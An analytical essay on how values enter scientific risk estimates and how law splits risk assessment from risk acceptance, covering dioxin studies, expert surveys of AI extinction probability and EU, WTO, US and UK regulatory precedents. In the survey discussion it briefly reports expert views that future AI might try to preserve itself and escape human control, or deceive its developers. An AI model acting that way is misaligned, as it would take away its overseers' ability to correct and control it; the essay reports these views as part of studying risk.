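1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses in the course of their work.
2. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence for it is strong enough.
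4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A scientist should demand much more evidence about the drug, because a mistake about it could kill people.

A simple decision rule makes the same point. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, a the cost of accepting it if it is false, and b the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × b. Accepting is better when

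p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly calling a drug safe is as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, a scientist needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that it's safe before she calls it safe. If the first mistake is 999 times as bad as the second, she should be more than 99.9 per cent sure. Laboratory evidence can raise or lower the probability that the drug is safe, but it can't show how many times worse one mistake is than the other.

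The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this problem *inductive risk*, meaning the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis and the consequences of each error.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. One of his reasons was that people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so a scientist can't accept "this batch contains no live virus" once and for all. She can give everyone the same probability, and each user can supply his own a and b, as the surgeon's two patients did.

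Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 per cent has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 2 per cent, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. As a general claim about probability, this is not entirely convincing. Someone can be 70 per cent sure that it will rain without first investigating her own confidence and accepting a theory about it. But researchers reach a published risk estimate through data, categories and models, and they have to accept some of these before they can calculate anything.

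### Three readings of the same rats

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, looked for value judgments in these earlier stages of research. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant. Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats different doses of dioxin for two years and published the results in 1978. Regulators relied heavily on the number of female rats with liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of liver tissue for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the paper industry's request in 1990.

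| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | Rats with tumours, 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Nobody had repeated the experiment, so the differences came entirely from how pathologists classified the slides. The seven members of the 1990 team used new categories meant to make classification clearer, but they still disagreed and had to take majority votes.

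The number of tumours also changed among the rats that received no dioxin, which cancels out part of the difference between the readings. At the middle dose of 10 nanograms, the share of rats with tumours was about 30 percentage points higher than in the undosed group in the 1978 reading, 35 points higher in 1980 and 16 points higher in 1990. All three readings suggest that dioxin at this dose causes tumours, but the largest estimate of the effect is more than twice the smallest.

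A pathologist who calls every borderline case harmless will produce few false positives and more false negatives, so dioxin will look safer than it is and regulators may allow too much of it. If she calls them all cancerous, regulators may impose needless costs on industry. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading. Douglas argues that the pathologists could foresee these consequences and had to lean toward one reading or the other when the slides were unclear. She doesn't accuse any of them of cheating.

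The usual protection is to hide from the pathologist which animals received the chemical. If she errs in the same direction on every slide, her errors should then roughly cancel when she compares the groups. But the two higher doses also caused liver damage visible under the microscope, so an experienced pathologist could recognise those slides, which included most of the borderline cases.

Another choice was how large a difference between the groups should count as a real effect. By convention, toxicologists accept a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. A stricter standard would produce fewer false positives but miss more real harms. Larger experiments would reduce both errors, but they are expensive. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of only 200 rats.

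Scientists also had to decide what to assume about doses too low to test directly. They could assume that dioxin causes no cancer below some threshold, or draw a line from the tested doses down to zero, so that even a tiny dose carries a tiny risk. The lowest dose in the Dow study caused no detectable increase in tumours, which is consistent with a threshold but also with a small risk. If that dose gave cancer to an extra 1 per cent of rats, one would expect only half an extra case among 50 animals, which is too few to detect. The same 1 per cent would mean 10,000 extra cancers among a million people.

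There is also evidence for a threshold. In the 1990 reading, eight of the nine rats with tumours at the middle dose had liver damage, as did all 18 at the highest dose. If liver damage causes the tumours, and low doses don't damage the liver, low doses may not cause cancer. Countries that assumed a threshold set their acceptable dioxin levels about a hundred times as high as countries that did not.

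A defender of Jeffrey can answer that the scientists should publish all three readings and both dose-response curves. This is good advice when there are few such choices. But the 1983 National Research Council committee counted close to fifty points in a risk assessment at which scientists must choose between plausible options. With two options at each point, there would be about a quadrillion combinations. Researchers have to make most of these choices themselves, and the people who use their estimates will never hear about many of them.

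Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands before accepting a claim, but not to count as evidence themselves. Wanting dioxin to be safe, for example, is no reason to believe that it is. Values also matter less as uncertainty shrinks, because there is little point in weighing the consequences of a mistake that is very unlikely.

### Scientists' politics and their science

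Douglas shows that scientists have room to let their values affect an estimate. In *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, Lynn (1986) tried to find out whether they do so in practice. She interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who study workplace health hazards, in New York, Cincinnati and North Carolina. They worked for companies, government agencies or universities.

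Lynn found that 80 per cent of industry scientists believed that cancer-causing chemicals have a safe threshold, compared with 37 per cent of government scientists. When asked whether a substance that conclusively causes tumours in laboratory animals should count as a cancer risk to humans, 27 per cent of industry scientists agreed, compared with 52 per cent of university scientists and 69 per cent of government scientists. The pattern remained after controlling for age, sex, region, religion and family background.

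The scientists' beliefs about thresholds also correlated with how they voted. Among those who had voted for one of the two main candidates in the 1980 presidential election, 31 of the 49 who believed in thresholds chose Ronald Reagan, compared with 8 of the 26 who rejected them.

The science alone can't easily explain this pattern, because voting for Reagan isn't evidence about how chemicals cause cancer. But the pattern doesn't show that employers or politics changed anybody's scientific opinions. People who already believed in thresholds may have been more willing to work for chemical companies and more inclined to vote for a candidate who promised less regulation. Nor were the industry scientists simply hostile to regulation, since two-thirds wanted to keep the existing rules that protected workers from risks like cancer, and 89 per cent supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose.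 At most, Lynn's survey shows that a government that knew where its advisers worked could have predicted much of their advice on an unsettled question.

Lynn connects her results to a term the physicist Alvin Weinberg introduced in 1972. He called a question *trans-scientific* if people can state it in scientific terms but scientists cannot answer it. His main example was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Testing for the tiny increase in mutations that scientists expected at one such dose would take about 8 billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident, since nobody can run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years and count the failures. Weinberg thought the dispute over low-level radiation would have been more sensible if the participants had admitted from the start that the question was trans-scientific.

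The probability that AI will cause human extinction is trans-scientific in the same sense. Researchers can test how AI systems behave, and the results can make some disasters look more or less likely. But they can't measure the probability of extinction by building superintelligence many times and counting how often humans die out.

### What is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe a chance of?

AI researchers who give a probability of catastrophe seem to be doing what Jeffrey wanted. They report a number, and other people can decide whether the risk is acceptable. The largest collection of such numbers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run its survey four times since 2016. The survey's leader defends the method in the group's *FAQ*. The latest results appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered the questions in December 2024.

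The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and after removing people it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. The median answer to that question had been 5 per cent in the previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

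Readers need to know which outcomes these numbers cover. This definition of catastrophe includes permanent control by machines, even if people live comfortably under it. Readers therefore can't directly compare the researchers' 10 per cent with Jones's cutoffs, which cover only extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, has instead asked about AI killing at least a tenth of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek.

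A panel of 272 experts considered a still broader set of outcomes in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina would qualify on the financial measure. Each of these definitions may suit some purpose, but whoever picks one is judging which losses matter enough to count.

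The period matters just as much, because a percentage means little without a date. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade", according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's opening summary changes this to "this decade", which ends in about four years. A constant yearly risk is unrealistic, since AI will change and people will respond, but assuming one illustrates the difference. A 10 per cent chance over ten years would be about 1 per cent a year, while the same chance over four years would be about 2.6 per cent a year. At the lower rate, the total risk by 2100 would be roughly 54 per cent.

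A forecast also depends on what the forecaster expects governments and companies to do. The same 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. The number of risks above 10 per cent fell to five if people took practical steps to reduce them.

Most surveys ask for a single number that averages over these possibilities. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 2 per cent with strong regulation and 20 per cent without it, and gives strong regulation a 60 per cent chance. Her overall estimate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20, or 9.2 per cent. A legislator deciding whether to regulate needs the 2 and the 20, and would make a serious mistake by taking 9.2 per cent as the risk of doing nothing. A comment on a post by the writer Richard Hanania describes a worse mistake, in which a government cites forecasters' optimism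 as a reason not to restrict AI. Some forecasters may be optimistic because they expect restrictions, so the government would remove the basis for their forecast.

Forecasters who agree about the technology can still disagree about the politics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes some forecasters who expected early government restrictions and others who expected companies to restrain themselves voluntarily instead. The institute partly avoids this problem by asking forecasters to assume rapid AI progress when answering some questions. Forecasts that state their conditions are much more useful to someone whose decision will affect those conditions.

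Finally, forecasters need a *reference class*, a group of past cases to compare AI with. If a researcher thinks of AI as another powerful technology, she will notice that no earlier one caused human extinction. If she thinks of it as the arrival of a more capable species, she may consider what humans have done to other animals and be much more worried. This choice is mainly a factual judgment about what AI is like. But the evidence doesn't settle it, and forecasters may choose differently depending on whether they fear a false alarm or a missed disaster more.

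### How far apart are the experts?

According to Hanania, the middle half of answers to the December 2024 survey ran from 1 to 25 per cent. Even the choice between reporting the median and the mean could change a decision. Somebody with a cutoff of 15 per cent would have reason to go ahead if given the median of 10 per cent, but to stop if given the mean of 18 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. It is a reasonable summary if every respondent is equally likely to be right, but the median is better if the extreme answers are mostly careless.

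Question wording also affects the answers in ways nobody fully understands. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so one would expect fairly close dates.

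Critics have also objected that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the catastrophe question that added the word "unimpeded", and the median answer was around 50 per cent. But people who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most, so this result can't show how much the extra word mattered.

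About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited did not reply, and nobody knows how their views differ from those of the researchers who did. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it used to find researchers. Some of those people have given estimates in public. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, describes interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. The organisers acknowledge that their interviewees are not a representative sample.

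In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and AI safety researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks were exaggerated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might try to preserve itself and escape human control.

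These beliefs were closely related to when the experts wanted artificial general intelligence built, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Experts who wanted it soon rated the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" 3.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

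This resembles Lynn's finding about votes and thresholds, but it has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to switch off has good reason to want it sooner, whereas a belief about cancer thresholds is at best an indirect reason to vote for Reagan. Field's survey cannot show how much the experts' hopes for AI influence their technical beliefs and how much those beliefs influence their hopes.

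Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Only 15 per cent of the experts who were familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about how to control it, and when Field gave his participants short articles to read, their opinions barely changed.

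As in Lynn's study, opinions varied by occupation. On the same five-point scale, industry professionals gave the statement that people overstate the catastrophic risks an average of 3.57, and safety researchers gave it 1.57. Both groups have an interest in the answer. A safety researcher's career, for example, depends partly on there being a danger to study. However, only about 9 per cent of the sample were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The overall response rate was again about 10 per cent. These results are a reason to ask where an expert works before relying on her estimate, but they don't show which group is right.

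### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

Some critics think that governments should ignore these numbers altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reissued an essay that they had first published about two years earlier. They argue that there are only three known ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right:

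- *Induction*: counting similar cases in the past. A car insurer can look at thousands of accidents, but there are no previous cases of a superintelligent AI.
- *Deduction*: calculating the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can partly do this for asteroid impacts, because the orbits of asteroids follow physical laws. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop.
- *Subjective probability*: asking forecasters to put a number on their own judgment.

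AI forecasters have to rely on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the resulting numbers make vague intuitions look more precise than they are. People trust these numbers because most of the probabilities they encounter elsewhere come from tested methods. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using probabilities of existential catastrophe to justify public policy, but they do not oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects.

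They also object on moral grounds. They think a liberal state should not limit anyone's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and restricting the release of AI models would place heavy burdens on some people. A government that restricts AI because of a 10 per cent risk should be able to explain why the risk is 10 per cent, and no government can yet do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has validated these estimates. But a government has to decide how to act even without a good estimate. If it lets companies continue because nobody can justify the 10 per cent figure, it is acting as if the risk is low enough to accept, and nobody has validated that belief either. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, seems to take this view in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could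 Kill Humans*. He says that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, but that 10 per cent seems reasonable.

The moral objection also applies in both directions. Reasonable people can reject the belief that superintelligence would be safe, yet a company that builds it because it holds that belief exposes them to the risk anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that forecasts of existential risk might be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, but a company's decision about a risk of human extinction affects everyone.

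How precise an estimate someone needs depends on their cutoff. If the true probability of extinction is somewhere between 1 and 25 per cent, people with cutoffs of half a per cent or 40 per cent don't need a better estimate. Someone with a cutoff of 5 per cent can't decide from this range, so the criticism fully applies to them. Another comment on Hanania's post argues that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because either is high enough to justify large efforts to reduce it. Jones's results on safety spending support a version of this argument. Crude estimates can therefore show that a government should take precautions, but they can't justify a rule that permits a 4 per cent risk and forbids a 6 per cent one.

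### Who should supply the values in an estimate?

American regulators adopted the distinction between assessing and managing risk, but soon found it hard to keep values out of risk estimates. William Ruckelshaus, who led the Environmental Protection Agency, warned in 1983 that the public would lose confidence if it suspected that policy was influencing the agency's risk assessments. In a 1984 speech quoted by Lynn, he admitted that separating assessment from management was "rather more difficult to accomplish in practice" and that values influenced the assessments too.

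Since experts will be making value judgments anyway, one possible response is to give them more authority. In 1983 an American industry group proposed a central board of scientists to review regulatory agencies' risk assessments, and a congressman introduced a bill to create it. The epidemiologist Alice Whitmore objected that values enter almost every part of such an assessment, so the scientists' own values would drive the decision. The congressman withdrew his bill in 1984, after criticism from environmental groups and scientists.

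Whitmore's objection is a good one. A pathologist's training makes her the right person to examine an unclear slide, but not to decide how many unnecessary regulations are worth one prevented cancer. She can't avoid such judgments when she classifies the slide, which is a reason for other people to check them.

*Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) argues that there is no such thing as "real" or objective risk, and that the public should help assess risks as well as decide what to do about them. One of its examples is coal mining in the United States. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal, while accidental deaths per miner rose slightly. Whether mining became safer depends on whether one cares more about supplying the country with coal or about the danger to each miner.

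The example is a good reason to ask miners which measure to use. But once somebody has chosen the measure, the number of deaths is a matter of fact, and a public vote can't change it. Likewise, the public can reasonably say which AI catastrophes it wants researchers to study, over what period, and whether it would rather have false alarms or missed dangers, but it should not decide by majority vote whether a particular AI system can deceive its developers.

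The public or its representatives should therefore have a say both before and after experts produce an estimate. A legislature could instruct an agency to treat borderline tumours as cancerous when it sets safety standards. It could also ask AI researchers for separate estimates of the risks of extinction and loss of control, with and without regulation, and require them to explain what they compared AI with. The experts would still do the research, and would sometimes have to tell the legislature that its questions made no sense.

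Experts can also say which risks they would accept, as long as nobody mistakes this for an estimate. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A government would be foolish to ignore this evidence of how worried they are. But the researchers were also saying how they would trade AI's benefits against its dangers, which is not a matter of expertise.

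## How do law and regulation divide the work between experts and political authorities?

Governments had to divide this work long before AI, when they regulated animal feed, factory air and nuclear reactors. Most settled on a similar arrangement, in which scientists estimate the risk and a body with a political mandate decides whether to accept it. That body is usually an agency or a group of ministers, so neither scientists nor voters decide directly.

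### A ban against the committee's advice

For about 30 years, European farmers fed an antibiotic called virginiamycin to pigs and poultry to make them grow faster. By the late 1990s some governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. Virginiamycin belongs to a family of antibiotics called streptogramins. Doctors might need some of them as a last resort, and bacteria that resist one may resist the others.

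As Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle*, Denmark banned virginiamycin, a streptogramin antibiotic, from animal feed after a warning from its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for advice. In July 1998 the committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and that nobody could complete a risk assessment without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Days later, Denmark submitted a study of live rats as evidence that resistance could spread. The committee replied that the study added nothing new. That December the Council, made up of member states' ministers, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed throughout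 the EU.

The Council relied on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established that it is real. EU treaties mention the principle without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), published after the ban, explains how the Commission intends to use it. Scientists first evaluate the risk as completely as they can and state how uncertain each part of the evaluation is. Whether to act is then "an eminently political decision", which depends on what risk is acceptable to the society that bears it. Officials may ban the product, fund more research or do nothing, which the Commission also counts as a decision. If they act, they must treat similar risks alike, weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as evidence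 comes in.

The Commission also addressed the problem Douglas found in the dioxin studies, where scientists' values affected their estimates. Toxicologists build caution into their work, for example by dividing the highest apparently harmless dose by a safety factor. The Commission called this a "prudential approach" and held that it should be set as policy before the assessment starts. The precautionary principle is for officials to apply after the assessment. This division is sensible, but a policy set in advance can't settle how scientists should read a particular slide.

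Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued to overturn the ban. In 1999 the president of the EU's Court of First Instance refused to suspend the ban during the case because the consequences of resistance could be very serious, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health vs Consejo de la Union Europea* (2002), although it recorded that both sides agreed nobody had scientifically proved that the risk was real or how serious it was.

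Pfizer mainly complained that the Council had gone against its own scientific advisers. The judges answered that the advisory committee's job was to analyse the facts so that the institutions could make an informed decision, and that the Council could accept parts of that analysis and still reach a different conclusion. The Council had other studies suggesting that resistance could pass from animals to people, and resistance is almost irreversible once it spreads. The committee had looked at the immediate danger in Denmark, whereas the Council had to consider the whole EU and the long term. Requiring the Council to wait for proof of harm would have made the precautionary principle useless.

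The judges also explained why the committee did not have the final word. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, while the committee's members have no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority," they wrote. Experts' lack of authority over values leaves open who does have it, and the court placed it with whoever has to account for the decision to an elected body. That accountability is rather indirect for European voters, who elect neither the Commission nor, as a body, the Council.

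Political authority came with conditions. The institutions could not act on pure conjecture, and they had to obtain expert advice that was excellent, independent and transparent. If they rejected it, they had to give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question". The legal scholar Vesco Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, thinks this was the judgment's real achievement. In 519 paragraphs the judges examined whether the evidence could support the Council's conclusion, without asking whether they would have drawn it themselves. (He and Segnana differ on one fact. Segnana describes virginiamycin itself as a human medicine, while Paskalev writes that doctors used only its relatives.)

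Paskalev has a good argument for letting politicians reach their own conclusions from the evidence. A careful scientist assumes that a chemical has no effect until she has evidence of one. That is a good habit in research, but if regulators adopt her conclusion, they end up permitting chemicals because evidence of harm is lacking. He cites the British scientists who first assessed mad cow disease. They warned that they were dealing with something unfamiliar and that the disease was merely not known to infect people, but officials took this to mean that the risk was low.

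He also shows why it matters that authorities state their reasons. The European Food Safety Authority supported a genetically modified potato on two grounds: the potato was very unlikely to spread resistance to certain antibiotics, and those antibiotics were unimportant in medicine. The World Health Organisation then listed them as very important. The authority kept its conclusion but now argued that either ground was enough. Others could see this change only because the authority had published its original grounds. The change damaged its credibility, and five member states challenged the authorisation in court.

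But the duty to give reasons may have weakened the power it was meant to discipline. Paskalev shares other legal scholars' concern that this duty was so burdensome that EU institutions effectively never departed from their advisers again in the following decade. A politician who must match a committee's science before she can disagree with it will usually find it easier to agree, so in practice the scientists make the decision that the law gives to her.

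### Each country's own level of protection

A government that refuses a risk may also be shutting out another country's exports. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) addresses this conflict for food safety and animal and plant health. According to course material from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), the agreement's basic aim is to preserve each government's sovereign right to choose its level of health protection while preventing governments from using that right as cover for protectionism.

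The WTO agreement defines a country's "appropriate level of protection" as the level that the country itself deems appropriate, and notes that many members call this the "acceptable level of risk". It therefore explicitly leaves each country to decide how much risk to accept. But Article 5.1 requires countries to base their measures "on an assessment, as appropriate to the circumstances, of the risks". For example, a country can decide to tolerate no risk from imported salmon, but it can't ban the salmon without an assessment showing that there is a risk.

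In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones broke Article 5.1 because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. The ruling did not settle how much risk from hormones Europeans should accept. The European Commission took some comfort from the Appellate Body's finding that an assessment need not quantify the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum. Where the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 also lets a country act provisionally if it seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

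A country's choices must also be reasonably consistent. Australia banned imports of Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases, yet it admitted other fish that could carry disease. As Atik (2004) explains in *The Weakest Link*, the Appellate Body found against Australia because Article 5.5 forbids arbitrary differences between the levels of protection a country chooses, if those differences result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The judges needed no outside standard of what is acceptable, because they compared Australia's decision about salmon with its decisions about other fish.

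Trade law does not always separate the two tasks clearly. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement*, a legal study of these disputes, defends most of the Appellate Body's approach but questions its tests for whether evidence is sufficient and a risk assessment is appropriate, because strict tests may limit a state's freedom to choose how much risk to accept. A country that wants to avoid even speculative dangers gains little from that freedom if WTO judges require firm evidence before it can act.

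The agreement also does not specify who within a country should choose the level of protection, so a level set by a dictator has the same standing under it as one set by a parliament after a public debate.

### "Significant risk" in American law

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene, an industrial solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. OSHA reasoned that nobody had found a safe dose of a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. It did not estimate how many cancers the new limit would prevent.

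The Supreme Court struck the limit down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had asked for safe workplaces and that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a *significant risk* before it could tighten the limit.

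Stevens gave two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk plainly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant and act to reduce it. He left OSHA to draw the line between those two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. He wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". In a footnote he added that OSHA must support its estimate of the risk with substantial evidence, but that calling a risk of that size significant would be "based largely on policy considerations". This put the distinction between estimating and accepting a risk into American law three years before the National Research Council's report.

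In the same case, Justice William Rehnquist voted to strike down the limit for a different reason. Congress had told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", which in his view avoided the question of how much money their lives were worth. He thought the Constitution required elected representatives to make "the hard choices, and not the filling in of the blanks". Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the statute did not require the risk to be significant, and that the agency had to be able to protect workers when the evidence was too poor for a precise estimate.

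OSHA did the calculations and issued the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. Until then, employers could legally expose workers to ten times as much. Under the Benzene decision, an activity may continue until the agency has evidence of significant risk, whereas under *Pfizer* regulators could stop one while the evidence was still uncertain. Neither rule follows from the science, and each determines in advance who bears the burden while researchers are still collecting data.

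### Where the nuclear limits came from

Nuclear regulators went further than the judges and published numerical *risk thresholds*, which are stated limits on the probability and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will allow.

In Britain, Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. The HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), invited comments and revised the document in 1992. It extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

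The HSE divides risks into three regions. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below a lower limit is "broadly acceptable", and regulators normally ask only for ordinary care. A company may run a risk between the two limits only if it has made that risk as low as reasonably practicable. English judges explained "reasonably practicable" in a 1949 case about a coal mine. An employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so in a close case the employer has to pay for the measure.

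| Regulator | Risk | Level per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE, upper limit | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE, lower limit | Death of either | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| HSE, upper limit | One accident that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, goal | Prompt death in a reactor accident, for people living near the plant | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
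| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, goal | Fatal cancer from the plant, for people living in the area | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer |

The upper limits are based on past practice. The limit for workers, 1 in 1,000, was roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs in Britain, and the limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, was close to the average person's chance of dying on the roads. The HSE set a lower limit for the public because people near a plant are not paid to accept the danger and may not have chosen it. For new nuclear stations, it proposed a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000.

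The American goals followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission held workshops, published drafts for comment and tried the goals out for several years before adopting its policy statement on them in 1986. The commission first set two goals in words. People near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no greater than from other practical ways of generating electricity. The second goal is unusual because it names the alternatives. The commission then defined "no significant additional risk" as no more than a tenth of 1 per cent of the existing risk of accidental death. Americans at the time had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. The commission used the goals to guide its regulations but did not require every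 plant to prove it met them.

Congress had asked the commission for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Parliament had asked employers to do what was reasonably practicable. Specialists turned those phrases into these figures without a vote in either legislature, but they worked under commissioners appointed by politicians. The president appoints the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members and the Senate confirms them. The HSE worked under a commission, appointed by a minister, that included people nominated by employers and by trade unions. Both bodies published their reasoning so that anyone could criticise it, and an elected legislature could change their instructions.

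A third possibility, between rule by scientists and a popular vote, is for an expert agency to do the calculations and a legislature to have the power to replace the agency's answer. This has a considerable advantage over either of them working alone. The weakness, which Rehnquist saw, is that if the mandate is vague enough, the politicians have handed over the value judgment along with the calculations, and they can blame the agency when something goes wrong.

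### Who joins the discussion, and when?

The International Risk Governance Council, an independent foundation set up in Geneva in 2003, tried to make the value judgment harder to overlook. Its white paper *Risk Governance* (2005), written mainly by the German sociologist Ortwin Renn, gives it a stage of its own:

1. In pre-assessment, the participants agree on what the problem is.
2. In appraisal, scientists estimate the risk, and social scientists study what worries people about it.
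3. In the tolerability and acceptability judgment, the participants compare the evidence with what society values and decide whether the risk is acceptable as it is, tolerable if somebody reduces it, or intolerable.
4. In management, officials choose measures and carry them out.

Communication takes place during all four stages. The 1983 National Research Council report had put the third stage inside risk management, where an official choosing between a filter and a ban might never openly ask whether the risk was worth taking. Renn's arrangement requires somebody to ask that question. But if people accept options rather than risks, as Fischhoff argues, they can't judge a risk properly until someone has worked out the options. Renn partly allows for this by including possible substitutes for the technology among the considerations at the third stage.

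Renn also recommends that who takes part should depend on the kind of risk. Agency staff can handle a simple and familiar risk, but more experts should join if cause and effect are complicated. If the outcome is deeply uncertain, the people who stand to gain or lose should help decide how much caution is enough. If people disagree about the values at stake, there should be a wider public debate. The risk of an AI catastrophe would count as both deeply uncertain and disputed on values, so Renn's scheme is one of the few in this field that would involve the public directly and not just its representatives. The scheme is only a recommendation, because the council has no power over any regulator.

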